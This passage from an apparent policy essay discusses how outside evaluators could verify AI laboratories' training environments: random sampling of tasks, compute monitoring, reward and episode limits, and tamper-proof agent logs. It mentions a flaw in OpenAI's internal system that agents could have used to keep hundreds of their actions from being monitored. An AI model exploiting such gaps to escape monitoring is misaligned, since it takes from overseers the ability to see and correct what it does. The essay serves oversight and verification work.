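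A sample might be enough to find widespread violations. If 1% of 50,000 tasks break the rules, an evaluator who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 50 tasks (0.1%) do, the chance falls to 26%. Those 50 could still have a large effect, because the developer can make the model attempt them far more often than the others. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample from the model's attempts instead of the list of tasks, so that heavily used tasks are more likely to turn up.

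Computing power is easier to monitor than task difficulty because it requires physical chips and electricity, and inspectors can count processors and the hours they run. Task difficulty has no comparable physical measure. A thousand attempts at 40-hour tasks can use the same computing power as 40,000 attempts at one-hour tasks, and replacing familiar bugs with unfamiliar ones that take equally long to fix may use no extra computing power. Purchase records from companies that sell training environments would help a little, but laboratories also build their own environments and generate tasks with software.

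Even people with full access miss things. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

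Some limits are much easier to check than the absence of loopholes in an environment. Since its April freeze, Anthropic has required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification. The specification could include a maximum episode length and a maximum reward, and software could block anything that exceeded them. OpenAI has proposed keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would let an evaluator confirm later that the limits had applied throughout the run. Both measures would make simple violations harder to hide, but neither would establish whether a task rewards an agent for planning beyond its episode.

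The records would cover only the runs that a company disclosed. Monitoring computing power could help, because the evaluator could compare the recorded training with the total computing used and ask about any large gap. But a small secret run would be nearly impossible to find this way. The computing power Mercor used to train GLM 4.7 cost less than 0.003% of the amount projected for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.
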